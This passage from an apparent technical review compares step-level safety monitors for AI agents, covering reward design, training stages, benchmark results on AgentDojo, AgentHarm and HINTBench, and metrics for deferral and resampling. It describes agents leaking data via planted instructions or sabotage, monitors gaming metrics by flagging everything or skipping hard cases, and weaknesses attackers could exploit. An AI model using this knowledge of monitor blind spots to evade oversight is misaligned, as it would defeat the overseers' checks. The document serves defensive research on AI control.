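The four versions of reinforcement learning differ mainly in how they balance the two kinds of error, and their overall accuracy varies by less than a point. Zheng and colleagues repeated their tests three times without retraining the model, so the repeats don't measure how much accuracy would vary between training runs. The fixed weights were too strong, leaving the monitor worse on unsafe cases than on safe ones. Milder weights might have given results close to those of Balance-GRPO, whose main advantage would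 then be that nobody has to find the right weights by trial and error.

The class-count weight also made training less sensitive to the mix of safe and unsafe examples. With plain GRPO, accuracy was 79.6 per cent when three-quarters of the examples were unsafe and 84.0 per cent when three-quarters were safe. With the weight, the two figures were 81.5 and 83.3.

The change in balance affected how a working agent performed in tests where the guard blocks unsafe tool calls and the agent gets a message asking it to revise the action. On AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions, Balance-GRPO raised the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed from 85.3 to 90.7 per cent, while successful attacks rose from 0.9 to 1.2 per cent. Without any guard, attacks succeeded 25.1 per cent of the time. AgentHarm, where users themselves ask for harmful things, was harder. StepGuard cut the agent's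 score for malicious actions from 22.8 to 3.4, but the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed also fell, from 70.9 to 52.8 per cent.

Rewarding a monitor for correct verdicts can, if training runs long enough, leave little difference between its scores for doubtful and obvious steps, and a deferral budget depends on that difference. Suppose a step is harmful with probability 0.6. A monitor that always answers "unsafe" is right 60 per cent of the time, while one that answers "unsafe" in 60 per cent of its attempts is right only 52 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the monitor towards always answering "unsafe", whether the probability of harm is 0.6 or 0.95. Cross-entropy avoids this because it is lowest when the monitor's probability matches the true one. Short training and a penalty for drifting from the starting model, both of which Zheng and colleagues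 used, limit the effect.

### Guards compared on whole runs and single steps

Zheng and colleagues tested StepGuard against other monitors on three whole-run benchmarks and two single-step ones. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Monitor | Parameters | Whole runs | Single steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, not trained as a guard | 4 billion | 70.5 | 79.3 |
| AgentDoG | 4 billion | 74.1 | 52.5 |
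| ShieldAgent | 7 billion | 76.4 | 60.8 |
| TS-Guard | 7 billion | 71.5 | 84.0 |
| StepGuard | 4 billion | 83.0 | 84.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | not published | 83.0 | 81.3 |

AgentDoG was trained to judge complete runs, and TS-Guard was trained to judge single tool calls before they execute. AgentDoG is slightly better on whole runs, and TS-Guard is better by more than 30 points on single steps. The comparison can't show whether the labels caused this gap, because the two monitors also have different base models and training data. The team that built TS-Guard also made the benchmark behind both single-step tests, so its training probably prepared it for cases of that kind. Each guard used its own prompt. Some guards, including TS-Guard, have three possible verdicts, and for these Zheng and colleagues tried both ways of converting the middle verdict and kept the better result.

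AgentDoG can be compared more closely with its own starting model. Training on complete runs raised whole-run accuracy from 70.5 to 74.1 per cent but lowered single-step accuracy from 79.3 to 52.5 per cent. AgentDoG caught 98.8 per cent of unsafe cases but cleared only 26.5 per cent of safe ones, against 74.7 and 94.4 per cent for TS-Guard, which suggests a reason for the drop. It may have learned to react to risk anywhere in the record. That is appropriate for judging a complete run, but it would wrongly flag a harmless action that follows a suspicious message. Accuracy at one threshold also can't rule out that a different threshold would recover part of the loss.

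Changing the content of the training data can also change these averages. When Zheng and colleagues added 1,000 examples of openly harmful requests to StepGuard's reinforcement learning, its single-step average rose from 84.8 to 88.2 per cent. That gain is larger than StepGuard's lead over TS-Guard, and it came from adding examples of a type of harm that the earlier data had covered poorly.

### Where the reward is assigned

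Gu and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They trained monitors from the same untrained four-billion-parameter model on the same recorded runs, but varied how reinforcement learning assigned credit. The monitor makes eight attempts at each recorded run, each time judging the actions in order. "Continue" moves it to the next recorded action, and "ask" or "stop" ends the attempt.

| How a decision gets its credit | Unsafe runs missed | Safe runs never flagged | $J$ |
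|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.3 | 64.1 | 28.5 |
| One reward for the whole attempt | 31.5 | 73.4 | 39.6 |
| A reward for each step, compared with the task's other steps | 34.8 | 74.3 | 34.8 |
| Rewards from this step onward, compared at the same prefix (GiGPO) | 38.3 | 79.7 | 38.8 |
| A reward for each step, compared at the same prefix (SAPO) | 26.4 | 70.1 | 41.2 |

Rewarding each step separately did worse than one reward for the whole attempt. The report run shows how this can happen. Suppose that only step 8 is harmful, that all eight attempts correctly continue through steps 1 to 7, and that two of them stop at step 8 while six let it run. A success counts as +1 and a failure as −1, and credit is the reward minus the average of the group it is compared with. (For comparisons at the same prefix, the average leaves out the decision itself, as in SAPO.)

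| Credit | "Continue" at steps 1 to 7 | "Stop" at step 8 | "Continue" at step 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward for the attempt | +1.5 in two attempts, −0.5 in six | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Each step, compared with all steps | +0.19 | +0.19 | −1.81 |
| Each step, compared at the same prefix | 0 | +1.71 | −0.57 |

With one reward per attempt, the credit at each of the first seven steps adds up to zero over the eight attempts, because two gains of 1.5 cancel six losses of 0.5. The attempts differ only at step 8, so the reward has a consistent effect only there. With a separate reward for each step, the average reward over all 64 decisions is 0.81, because nearly all of them are easy and correct. Stopping the leak then gets no more credit than letting the agent format charts, and 56 of the 58 decisions with positive credit are routine. Comparing decisions at the same prefix removes the credit for routine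 steps and gives the most credit to the correct stop.

Gu and colleagues explain their result in these terms, which is plausible but probably incomplete. Subtracting a different average changes how noisy the training is but not its average direction over many samples, as they note about their own average. SAPO also gives half of the total weight to steps that call for intervention, however few they are, while the other methods weight each kind of step by how many there are. No version in the test combined plain step rewards with this balancing, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

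The paper's analysis also treats an attempt as successful if the monitor intervenes inside the labelled window. If the experiment did the same, even the reward for whole attempts relied on step labels. The results are therefore more relevant to how to use step labels than to whether to collect them.

Gu and colleagues report no repeated training for the methods in this test, so chance variation has to be estimated from the complete StepSafe. They trained it three times and got a mean $J$ of 52.9 with a standard deviation of 0.8. If the other methods vary as much, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 1.1. The gaps between SAPO and plain step rewards (6.4 points) and between plain step rewards and one reward per attempt (4.8 points) are then very unlikely to be chance, but the 1.6 points between SAPO and one reward per attempt could easily be. The true variation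 may be larger than 0.8, because late in training the score with one reward per attempt fluctuated more than twice as much as StepSafe's. Compared with one reward per attempt, SAPO missed five percentage points fewer of the unsafe runs but flagged three points more of the safe ones.

### A reward that depends on the stage

In SAPO, the reward for a decision depends on where the step lies in the intervention window.

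| Stage of the run | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first sign of risk, or anywhere in a safe run | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From the first sign until the violation | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the violation, if harm is still some steps away | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| After the violation, before the last preventable step | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 |

In the report run, the monitor would get the highest reward by asking about the salary file at step 4. If it didn't ask then, stopping would be the best answer at every step from 5 to 8. Adjusting the rewards in the table is also a convenient way to tune the monitor. When Gu and colleagues raised the reward for correctly continuing from 1 to 1.25, the share of safe runs that the complete StepSafe left alone rose from 80.0 to 84.3 per cent, and the share of unsafe runs it missed rose from 27.6 to 32.4 per cent.

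Grading the reward by stage did little for detection. $J$ was 41.2 with the graded reward and 41.0 with a plain reward that scored only whether the monitor intervened, using the same comparison at each prefix. The graded reward did lead the monitor to use "stop" more often, in 71.7 per cent of unsafe runs compared with 62.9 per cent under the plain reward. This is unsurprising because the plain reward treats "ask" and "stop" alike.

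A team training a monitor for deferral could keep the method but change the table to reward a flag at the first harmful step and penalise flags at steps 6 and 7, where replacing the action achieves nothing. The team would also have to let an attempt continue after a flag. In the present design, a flag at step 4 ends the attempt, which then provides no training at step 8.

### The stages of StepSafe's training

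The complete StepSafe is trained first on the supervised examples, then with SAPO and a third kind of training alongside it. In a separate test, Gu and colleagues paired 327 unsafe runs with safe runs of the same tasks. A pair counts as correct only if the monitor flags the unsafe run and not the safe one.

| Training so far | Unsafe runs missed | Safe runs never flagged | $J$ | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
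| None | 33.3 | 64.1 | 28.5 | 36.4 |
| Supervised examples | 35.4 | 81.8 | 46.2 | 70.9 |
| With SAPO | 27.2 | 79.1 | 51.9 | 68.2 |
| With the monitor's own false alarms as well | 27.6 | 80.0 | 53.0 | 75.5 |

The supervised examples produced most of the improvement in $J$, almost entirely by reducing false alarms. SAPO then made the monitor catch more unsafe runs but also wrongly flag slightly more safe ones.

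The third part deals with a weakness of comparing answers at the same prefix. If all eight answers agree, the comparison provides no training signal, even if all are wrong. At the start of reinforcement learning, this was true of about 60 per cent of the prefixes that Gu and colleagues sampled. The monitor was already right on most of them, but on 5 per cent of all prefixes it gave the same wrong answer eight times. To correct this, they use a form of self-distillation in which a second copy of the monitor receives extra information. The copy only calculates how likely each word of the monitor's answer would have been with that information, and training reinforces the words that the information makes more likely.

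For steps that need intervention, the extra information is the correct verdict and a description of the violation. Safe steps have no violation to describe, so the copy gets rules drawn from the monitor's own false alarms. When the monitor has made a similar mistake at least three times, in at least two runs, it writes a rule for when such an action is harmless. One rule might be that copying a confidential file is fine if the user asked for it. Before adopting a rule, the system tests it on up to three of the false alarms behind it and up to five similar violations. The rule has to clear at least half of those false alarms and none of the violations.

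Descriptions of violations alone lowered the share of safe runs left untouched from SAPO's 79.1 per cent to 77.1, and adding the false-alarm rules raised it to 80.0. The standard deviation of this measure across three trainings of the complete StepSafe was 0.8, so the 2.9 points gained from the rules are probably real. The 0.9-point gain over SAPO alone is less clear, as are the last 1.1 points of $J$. The gain in correct pairs, from 68.2 to 75.5 per cent, or about 24 pairs, is better supported. Gu and colleagues report it as statistically significant, though the 327 pairs come from only 36 tasks and so aren't fully independent.

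Training had little effect on the prefixes where all eight answers had been wrong. After SAPO alone, 15.1 per cent of later answers matched the labels, compared with 16.9 per cent after the complete method.

### Lighter monitors

StepGuard and StepSafe are language models that write out their reasoning. StepGuard took about 0.6 seconds per check on AgentDojo, or 7 per cent of the total task time. Two other monitors trained on step labels use much less computation at each step.

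The linear probe in *Agent MechSuits* takes the vector $h$ of the agent's internal activations at one layer and computes

$$p=\sigma(w^\top h+b),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training fits only $w$ and $b$, with the cross-entropy loss given above. The probe judged 99.2 per cent of test steps correctly for the agent built on LLaMA-3.1-8B, 97.5 per cent for Qwen-2.5-7B and 95.4 per cent for Gemma-2-9B. Gemini 3 Pro, the best language-model judge in the same comparison, was less accurate for all three agents.

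These results are good for such a simple method, but the test conditions were favourable. The researchers had left out the preparatory steps, and about half of the LLaMA test steps were harmful, so the test had little of the imbalance found in complete runs. They also seem to have chosen the layer by its accuracy on the test tasks, though this probably makes little difference for Qwen, where four layers did equally well. For LLaMA, the published figures imply one to three false alarms on 228 harmless steps. At that rate, an honest run of 24 steps would have 0.1 to 0.3 false alarms on average. The probe was much weaker outside its training conditions, and it did not trigger reliably when the malicious goal came from text the agent read instead of from the user.

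DreamGuard, the monitor from Lin and colleagues, keeps a fixed-size summary of the run and updates it after each step, so a check takes no longer at step 100 than at step 5. The average is 25 milliseconds. In the first stage of training, DreamGuard learns to predict a numerical summary of the next tool result. In the second, it learns two scores from the predicted state. The immediate-hazard score estimates whether the proposed action would do harm, and is trained on the step labels. The prefix-risk score is trained on the decaying targets described earlier. Both use cross-entropy loss.

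The monitor smooths the prefix-risk score over time in two ways, with a long-running average $p^{\text{ema}}$ and an average over the last few steps $p^{\text{win}}$. It then combines both with the hazard score. Leaving out the weights that it gives them, the combined score is

$$S=1-(1-p^{\text{haz}})(1-p^{\text{ema}})(1-p^{\text{win}}).$$

In their live test, Lin and colleagues report a safety rate of 72.9 per cent.

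The combined score can be misleading for deferral because it stays high after the suspicious action has passed. For example, if both averages are 0.4 and the hazard score is 0.1 when the agent formats the charts at step 6, the combined score is 0.68. The hazard score alone would be a better basis for both deferral and resampling, since it depends on the proposed action and is trained to predict the harm in that action.

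## Measuring whether a monitor flags the right step

A test on whole runs counts an attack as detected even if the monitor flags only the chart formatting at step 6 of the report run, or flags the attack too late. In the tests by Gu and colleagues, Qwen3Guard flagged 43.7 per cent of unsafe runs but only 24.4 per cent in time, so in about 44 per cent of the unsafe runs it flagged, the flag came after the harm was done.

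### Scoring the position of a flag

Let $t^*$ be the labelled step and $\hat t$ the step the monitor picks. There are four common ways to compare them:

- **Exact step accuracy** is the share of runs in which $\hat t = t^*$.
- **Accuracy within a tolerance** of $k$ steps is the share in which $|\hat t - t^*| \le k$.
- **Distance from the boundary** is the average of $|\hat t - b|$, where $b$ is the step that violates the policy.
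- **First intervention relative to the harm** is $\hat t - h$, where $\hat t$ is the first flag and $h$ the last preventable step. Negative values are early and positive values are too late.

The table applies them to the report run, with step 8 as the target throughout.

| Steps flagged | Exact | Within three | Distance | First flag | If the first flag stops the run | If each flag causes a deferral |
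|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | 7 | 7 early | no leak | leak |
| 6 | no | yes | 2 | 2 early | no leak | leak |
| 8 | yes | yes | 0 | on time | no leak | no leak, unless the agent tries again |
| 9 | no | yes | 1 | 1 late | leak | leak |
| All ten | no | no | 7 | 7 early | no leak | no leak, at the price of ten deferrals |

Only exact accuracy separates the flag on step 8 from the flags on steps 6 and 9 in the way deferral requires. Accuracy within three steps counts a flag on the email in step 9 as correct, although the salaries are already public by then. Distance gives a flag one step early the same score as a flag one step late. It is also undefined for a run without a flag, so if a test leaves those runs out, a monitor can improve its average by not flagging hard cases.

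Exact accuracy also has a weakness, because it depends on how the tester chooses $\hat t$. If $\hat t$ is the step with the highest score in the finished run, a monitor can have perfect accuracy without a usable threshold. If $\hat t$ is the first flag, a monitor that flags steps 6 and 8 gets no credit for catching a leak at step 8, although deferral would prevent it. A more direct test for deferral would set the threshold so that the monitor raises, say, one flag per ten honest runs, then count the attacks in which it flags the harmful step, regardless of any other flags. For resampling, the natural measure is the share of matched pairs in which the harmful action gets the higher score, where guessing gives 50 per cent. The results below include neither measure.

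### What guessing achieves

In a run of $n$ steps, a random guess lands within $k$ steps of a target in the interior with probability

$$\frac{2k+1}{n}.$$

In a 24-step run, a step picked at random has a 7/24 chance, or about 29 per cent, of falling within three steps of the target, provided the target is at least three steps from either end. The chance drops to 17 per cent for a target at step 1, and averages 27 per cent over all possible targets. For a target away from the ends, it is 7 per cent in a 100-step run and 70 per cent in a ten-step run. The share of flags that fall within three steps of the target is therefore hard to interpret without the lengths of the runs.

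Distances also need to be compared with guessing. If the target and the guess both fall at random among $n$ steps, they are on average $(n^2-1)/(3n)$ steps apart, which is 8.0 for 24 steps and 2.3 for seven. Gu and colleagues report that the first "stop" from their monitor, StepSafe, came 1.94 steps from the boundary on average. The runs they used for reinforcement learning average about seven actions. If the test runs are about as long, 1.94 is not much better than guessing, though the monitor may beat guessing by more in the longer runs.

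### Credit for early flags

Measuring only whether a flag comes in time favours monitors that flag everything. A monitor that flags the first action of every run is never late and has the longest possible lead, which would be seven steps in the report run.

Gu and colleagues guard against this by also counting the safe runs that a monitor never flags. The table gives percentages, except for the combined score $J$, which is in points. The top row is a calculation.

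| Monitor | Unsafe runs not flagged in time | Safe runs never flagged | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that flags every action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7 | 34.7 | 30.8 |
| AgentDoG | 8.2 | 41.3 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0 | 82.5 | 66.6 |
| StepSafe, 8 billion parameters | 21.7 | 74.8 | 54.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2 | 88.5 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3Guard | 75.6 | 48.7 | −7.6 |

ShieldAgent would rank as the best real monitor on the first column alone, although it flags about two in three safe runs. Safe runs don't reveal every monitor that flags harmless steps. A monitor that recognised attack tasks from the first message and then flagged every action in them would have a perfect $J$. With a budget of two deferrals, it would use both on listing files and opening the revenue figures. To catch such a monitor, a test also has to count false alarms on the harmless steps of attack runs.

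Gu and colleagues tested when StepSafe first intervenes on 1,260 unsafe runs in which the agent acts at least once before the harm step, so that an early flag was possible. The larger StepSafe first intervened exactly at the harm step in 29.3 per cent of these runs, intervened earlier in 59.8 per cent, and missed 10.9 per cent. SafePred, the next-best open monitor at first intervening exactly at the harm step, did so in 22.1 per cent.

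The paper gives a fuller breakdown for the smaller, four-billion-parameter StepSafe, in percentages of unsafe runs. SAPO is the part of StepSafe's training that compares verdicts at the same prefix.

| Training | Two or more actions early | One action early | At the harm step | Late or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPO | 22.8 | 30.0 | 26.9 | 20.2 |
| Complete method | 19.5 | 29.4 | 29.7 | 21.3 |

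Gu and colleagues add the two middle columns and count the complete method as timely in 59.1 per cent of unsafe runs, since stopping one action early wastes at most one harmless action. For deferral, the first flag certainly falls on the right action in only 29.7 per cent of unsafe runs. If the figures for both model sizes describe the same runs, the larger model cuts misses from 21.3 to 10.9 per cent, and the whole gain consists of earlier flags, since the share at the harm step hardly changes.

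The test ends at the monitor's first intervention, so when the first flag comes early, we don't know whether the monitor would also have flagged the harmful action later in the run. Under deferral, the larger StepSafe could flag anywhere from 29.3 to 89.1 per cent of harmful actions. Continuing the recorded run after each flag would settle this with little extra work.

Here too, a monitor can flag the right step by chance, because these benchmarks have few actions before the harm. A monitor that flips a fair coin at every action would place its first flag on the harm step in 25 per cent of runs if the harm comes at the second action, and in 12.5 per cent if it comes at the third. It would also flag seven in eight safe runs of three actions, and StepSafe clearly doesn't flag that many.

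### How false alarms add up

If a monitor wrongly flags a harmless action with probability $f$, and errors at different steps are independent, it gets through $n$ harmless steps without a flag with probability $(1-f)^n$. The share of harmless runs with at least one flag is therefore

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per harmless step raises at least one false alarm in 21 per cent of 24-step runs and 63 per cent of 100-step runs. To keep that share at 5 per cent, the per-step rate must be 0.21 per cent for 24-step runs and 0.05 per cent for 100-step runs. Such low rates are hard to verify. Even with no false alarms, a test needs about 6,000 harmless steps to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.05 per cent.

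The same arithmetic explains why a good false-alarm rate on short runs says little about long ones. The smaller StepSafe leaves 80 per cent of safe runs alone. If those runs had five actions each, the rate would be 4.4 per cent per action, and on honest runs of 24 actions the monitor would flag 66 per cent. (Two of the five benchmarks in that test, R-Judge and *ATBench*, average only 5.4 and 9.0 turns.)

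A monitor can also appear skilled because its false alarms accumulate over long runs. A monitor that flags 1 per cent of all actions at random will flag at least one step in 63 per cent of 100-step attacks. Subtracting the share of honest runs it flags, which gives $J$, corrects for this only if honest runs are equally long. If honest runs have 24 steps, the random monitor flags 21 per cent of them and gets a $J$ of 42 points. Attacks that end early, for instance because the agent refuses, would bias $J$ downwards.

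For a monitor that stops the run, the share of honest runs with a flag is the right measure of harm, because one false alarm is enough to interrupt the work. With deferral, each false alarm separately risks harming the task, so the expected number of flags, $nf$, matters more. When $f$ is 1 per cent, $nf$ is 0.24 for a run of 24 steps and 1 for a run of 100. Suppose a needless deferral ruins an honest task one time in 20, because the trusted model is weaker. About 5 per cent of honest 100-step runs would then fail for this reason, whereas stopping at the first flag would interrupt 63 per cent of them.

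A needless resampling probably costs less, since the replacement still comes from the stronger agent. If each flag leads to three more draws, a rate of 1 per cent adds three generated actions per 100 steps, plus the monitor's work in scoring them. The price would be higher if the monitor tended to give its lowest score to the least useful candidate, such as an action that only asks the user to confirm. (These costs are invented, and both depend on how far the replacement differs from what the agent proposed.)

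False alarms in one run are rarely independent, because the prefixes overlap and a file that looks suspicious at step 4 is still there at step 10. Clustering lowers the share of runs with a flag but doesn't change the average number of flags per run. For example, if all the false alarms fall in 4 per cent of honest runs and cover a quarter of the steps in those runs, the rate is still 1 per cent per step, but an affected run of 24 steps would get six deferrals. A developer who reads only the average would not notice that a few users are getting much of their work from the weaker model.

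### HINTBench

*HINTBench* is one of the few benchmarks that test the same models on whole runs, on the location of harm and on prefixes. It covers mistakes that an agent makes without any attacker, such as cancelling a meeting after the user has withdrawn permission to cancel it. The researchers wrote 30 descriptions of environments such as banking and travel booking, and had a model generate safe runs in them. A model then proposed places for a mistake, and the researchers sampled one to three per run, changed the action or report there, and had the model write out the new run.

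Each risky step is one of five types: acting without the user's authority, relying on tools or permissions the agent lacks, asserting facts without evidence, skipping a required check, or losing track of what has happened. The five types divide into 12 subtypes.

Three annotators decided independently whether to accept each of 1,147 candidate runs. Pairs of annotators agreed 80.8 per cent of the time, for a kappa of 0.54. All three accepted 685 runs, all three rejected 131, and they disagreed on the other 331. The researchers selected 400 risky and 136 safe runs from the 685 that everyone accepted. They also rebuilt 60 runs from patterns found in audits of office agents. The kappa measures agreement on whether to accept a run, so it doesn't show how often people would find the same risky step on their own. Excluding the 331 disputed runs probably also made the benchmark easier.

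Three other people, who trained alongside the annotators but didn't see the labels, provided a human baseline. Since they learned the same rules and judged only undisputed runs, their scores are probably close to the best that people could do. The table gives scores out of 100 on the 536 generated runs. Detection is the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe runs. The other columns are F1 scores for risky steps. A predicted step counts as correct if it is within three steps of a labelled one. In the last two columns, it must also have the right type. The bottom row gives estimated scores for a rule that doesn't read the runs.

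| | Detection | Location only | Location and one of 5 types | Location and one of 12 subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.04 | 89.63 | 81.62 | 73.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.34 | 59.35 | 45.88 | 36.07 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 80.14 | 55.94 | 43.63 | 33.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.14 | 56.60 | 44.69 | 36.74 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.37 | 56.24 | 44.40 | 33.58 |
| Three fixed marks in every run | 43 | about 55 | about 14 | about 6 |

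The rule in the bottom row marks positions 7, 14 and 21. In a run of 24 steps, every position from 4 to 24 is within three steps of a mark. If all runs had that length and the risky steps were spread evenly over those positions, the rule would find about three-quarters of the risky steps, and about 44 per cent of its marks would be right. Judged on location alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is therefore only a few points better than a rule that ignores the run's content.

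The columns with types are much better evidence that the models find something, because the fixed rule nearly fails there, but they have the opposite fault of being too strict. When a step fits several types, the annotators followed an order of priority that the models' prompts didn't fully state. A model can therefore find the right step, give a defensible reason and still get no credit.

The models also miss some types of mistake more often than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 25 per cent of the steps where the agent acted without authority, but 64 per cent of those where it asserted an unsupported fact. Publishing a folder against the user's wishes belongs to the first, easier type. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 points higher on location but 4.2 points lower on detection with a high reasoning setting than with a low one. All these models date from the first months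 of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

*HINTBench* numbers the user's messages and the tools' replies as well as the agent's actions. Its average length of 24 therefore means about 12 actions, and a tolerance of three positions usually accepts only the action before or after the right one. (This also changes an earlier estimate. Copying the run label to every action in these risky runs would make about four in five of the positive labels wrong, instead of nine in ten.)

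One of the paper's measures favours models that call most runs safe. It counts a run as correct only if the model's verdict is right and its list of risky steps and types matches the labels exactly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets 13.4 per cent, while the much weaker Qwen3-32B gets 27.1 per cent, the highest of any model. A model that called every run safe would get 25.4 per cent, since an empty list is the right answer for the 136 safe runs. Qwen3-32B comes close to doing that, as it correctly clears 99 per cent of safe runs but detects only a third of the unsafe ones.

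For the prefix test, the researchers cut off each of the 400 risky runs just after its first risky action and took 400 prefixes at random from safe runs. The table gives the percentages of correct verdicts.

| Model | Complete runs: unsafe | Complete runs: safe | Prefixes: unsafe | Prefixes: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5 | 75.7 | 40.3 | 93.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 83.0 | 84.6 | 39.8 | 93.3 |
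| GPT-5.5 | 85.5 | 59.6 | 45.0 | 87.0 |
| AgentDoG (Qwen, 7 billion) | 95.8 | 7.4 | 95.8 | 6.3 |

The general models catch about half as many unsafe cases from a prefix as from a complete run. Part of the drop occurs because a complete run may contain two or three mistakes, and detecting any of them is enough for the right verdict, while the prefix contains only one. The prefix also shows less of the consequences. AgentDoG's results change little because it labels nearly everything unsafe in both tests.

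Claude Sonnet 4.6 raises false alarms on 6.5 per cent of safe prefixes. A live monitor judges a prefix at every action, so over 12 actions the model would flag 55 per cent of safe runs if its errors were independent. The true share is probably lower, since errors within a run are likely to cluster. When the model judges each finished run once, it flags 24 per cent of safe runs.

The prefix test is closer to live monitoring than the others, but it doesn't test whether a monitor can locate the risky step. All the safe prefixes come from safe runs, so a model can do well by recognising that a run has gone wrong somewhere. The test would be much more useful for deferral if it also included the same risky runs cut off one action earlier, because the monitor would then have to flag the longer prefix but not the shorter one.

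### Who&When from 2025 to 2026

Who&When has the longest series of results, but for a different target, the decisive step, whose correction would have saved a failed task. Zhang and colleagues reported a best accuracy of 14.2 per cent in 2025. GPT-4o judged one step after another in short runs and in long ones, each with and without the correct answer to the task, and the reported figure is a plain average of the four results. Most later papers either combine the runs or report the two groups separately, so quoting 14.2 per cent next to their figures is misleading.

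Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) retested the three 2025 methods in *DeFA* with newer models on all 184 runs, which allows a fairer comparison. To match this, the GPT-4o figures below are averages of the original results, weighted by the number of short runs (126) and long runs (58). All figures are percentages of exactly correct steps.

| Method | GPT-4o, given the answer | GPT-4o, not given it | Three models from 2026 |
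|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | about 14 | about 14 | about 14 |
| Reading the whole log at once | about 10 | about 10 | 14.7–17.9 |
| Judging steps in order | about 20 | about 13 | 22.3–27.2 |
| Choosing a half repeatedly | about 19 | about 14 | 31.5–37.5 |
| DeFA | | | 48.9–52.7 |

The newer models (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max) account for a large part of the progress on their own, especially for the method that repeatedly chooses the half of the log containing the mistake. The new method, DeFA, adds another 12 to 21 points with the same model. It first maps which steps use the results of which earlier steps. It then traces suspicious steps forward to see whether their effects reached the final answer, and a last model call compares the candidates. DeFA takes about nine model calls per run.

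Tracing how an error spread seems to matter more than finding candidate steps. With GLM-5.2, the final candidates included the right step in 83.2 per cent of runs, and DeFA chose it in 52.7 per cent. When Deng and colleagues kept the same candidates but removed the links that showed how an error spread, accuracy fell to 40.2 per cent. With 184 runs, the standard error is about 3.7 points, so this drop is probably real, but the differences between DeFA's three models could easily be due to chance.

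Counting near misses as correct changes which method scores higher. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reading the whole log at once found the exact step in 14.7 per cent of runs and came within three steps in 72.8 per cent, while DeFA scored 48.9 and 69.0 per cent. Coming within three steps is easy when two-thirds of the runs have at most ten steps. But even a tolerance of one step raises the score for reading the whole log from 14.7 to 46.2 per cent. This suggests that the model often found the right event but miscounted its position, a mistake that a monitor judging one proposed action at a time can't make.

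*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports results for short and long runs separately. Its method traces how steps depend on each other and checks whether correcting a step would have produced the expected answer. At best, it found the exact step in 46.0 per cent of short runs and 29.1 per cent of long ones. GPT-4o, judging steps in order, had found it in 15 to 26 per cent of short runs and 7 to 9 per cent of long ones. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues report a higher figure for SOAP on long runs, 34.5 per cent, but it covers only about half of them.

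Long runs remain hard for every method. In 2025, all three original methods fell to almost zero on runs of 93 to 130 steps. DeFA scored 45.8 per cent on runs of 11 to 32 steps and 17.2 per cent on runs of 33 to 130 steps. The latter figure is consistent with 5 runs out of 29. Some of the remaining errors may come from wrong labels. If a third of the labels in long runs were wrong, a perfect method would score only about 67 per cent.

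A live monitor cannot use most of this progress, because DeFA, FALAT and the method of choosing halves all read the finished run, including what the mistake led to. Judging steps in order is the only method in the table that works from a prefix, and with the newer models it reaches at most 27.2 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the target is the decisive step, and whether a step is decisive depends on how the run ends. A monitor looking for the first harmful step would not have to predict the ending.

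Deng and colleagues also used 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, whose creators planted the errors. On these runs, reading the whole log at once found 68 to 72 per cent of the decisive steps, and DeFA found 76 to 80 per cent. In the original dataset, reading the whole log at once found 15 to 18 per cent. Shorter runs may explain part of the difference, and some of the runs have more than one accepted answer. But planted errors are probably also easier to find, because a fault inserted into sound work stands out more than a mistake that came from the agent's own reasoning. The same could be true of planted sabotage, so a monitor's accuracy may be much higher on generated attacks than on attacks that an agent chose when to carry out.
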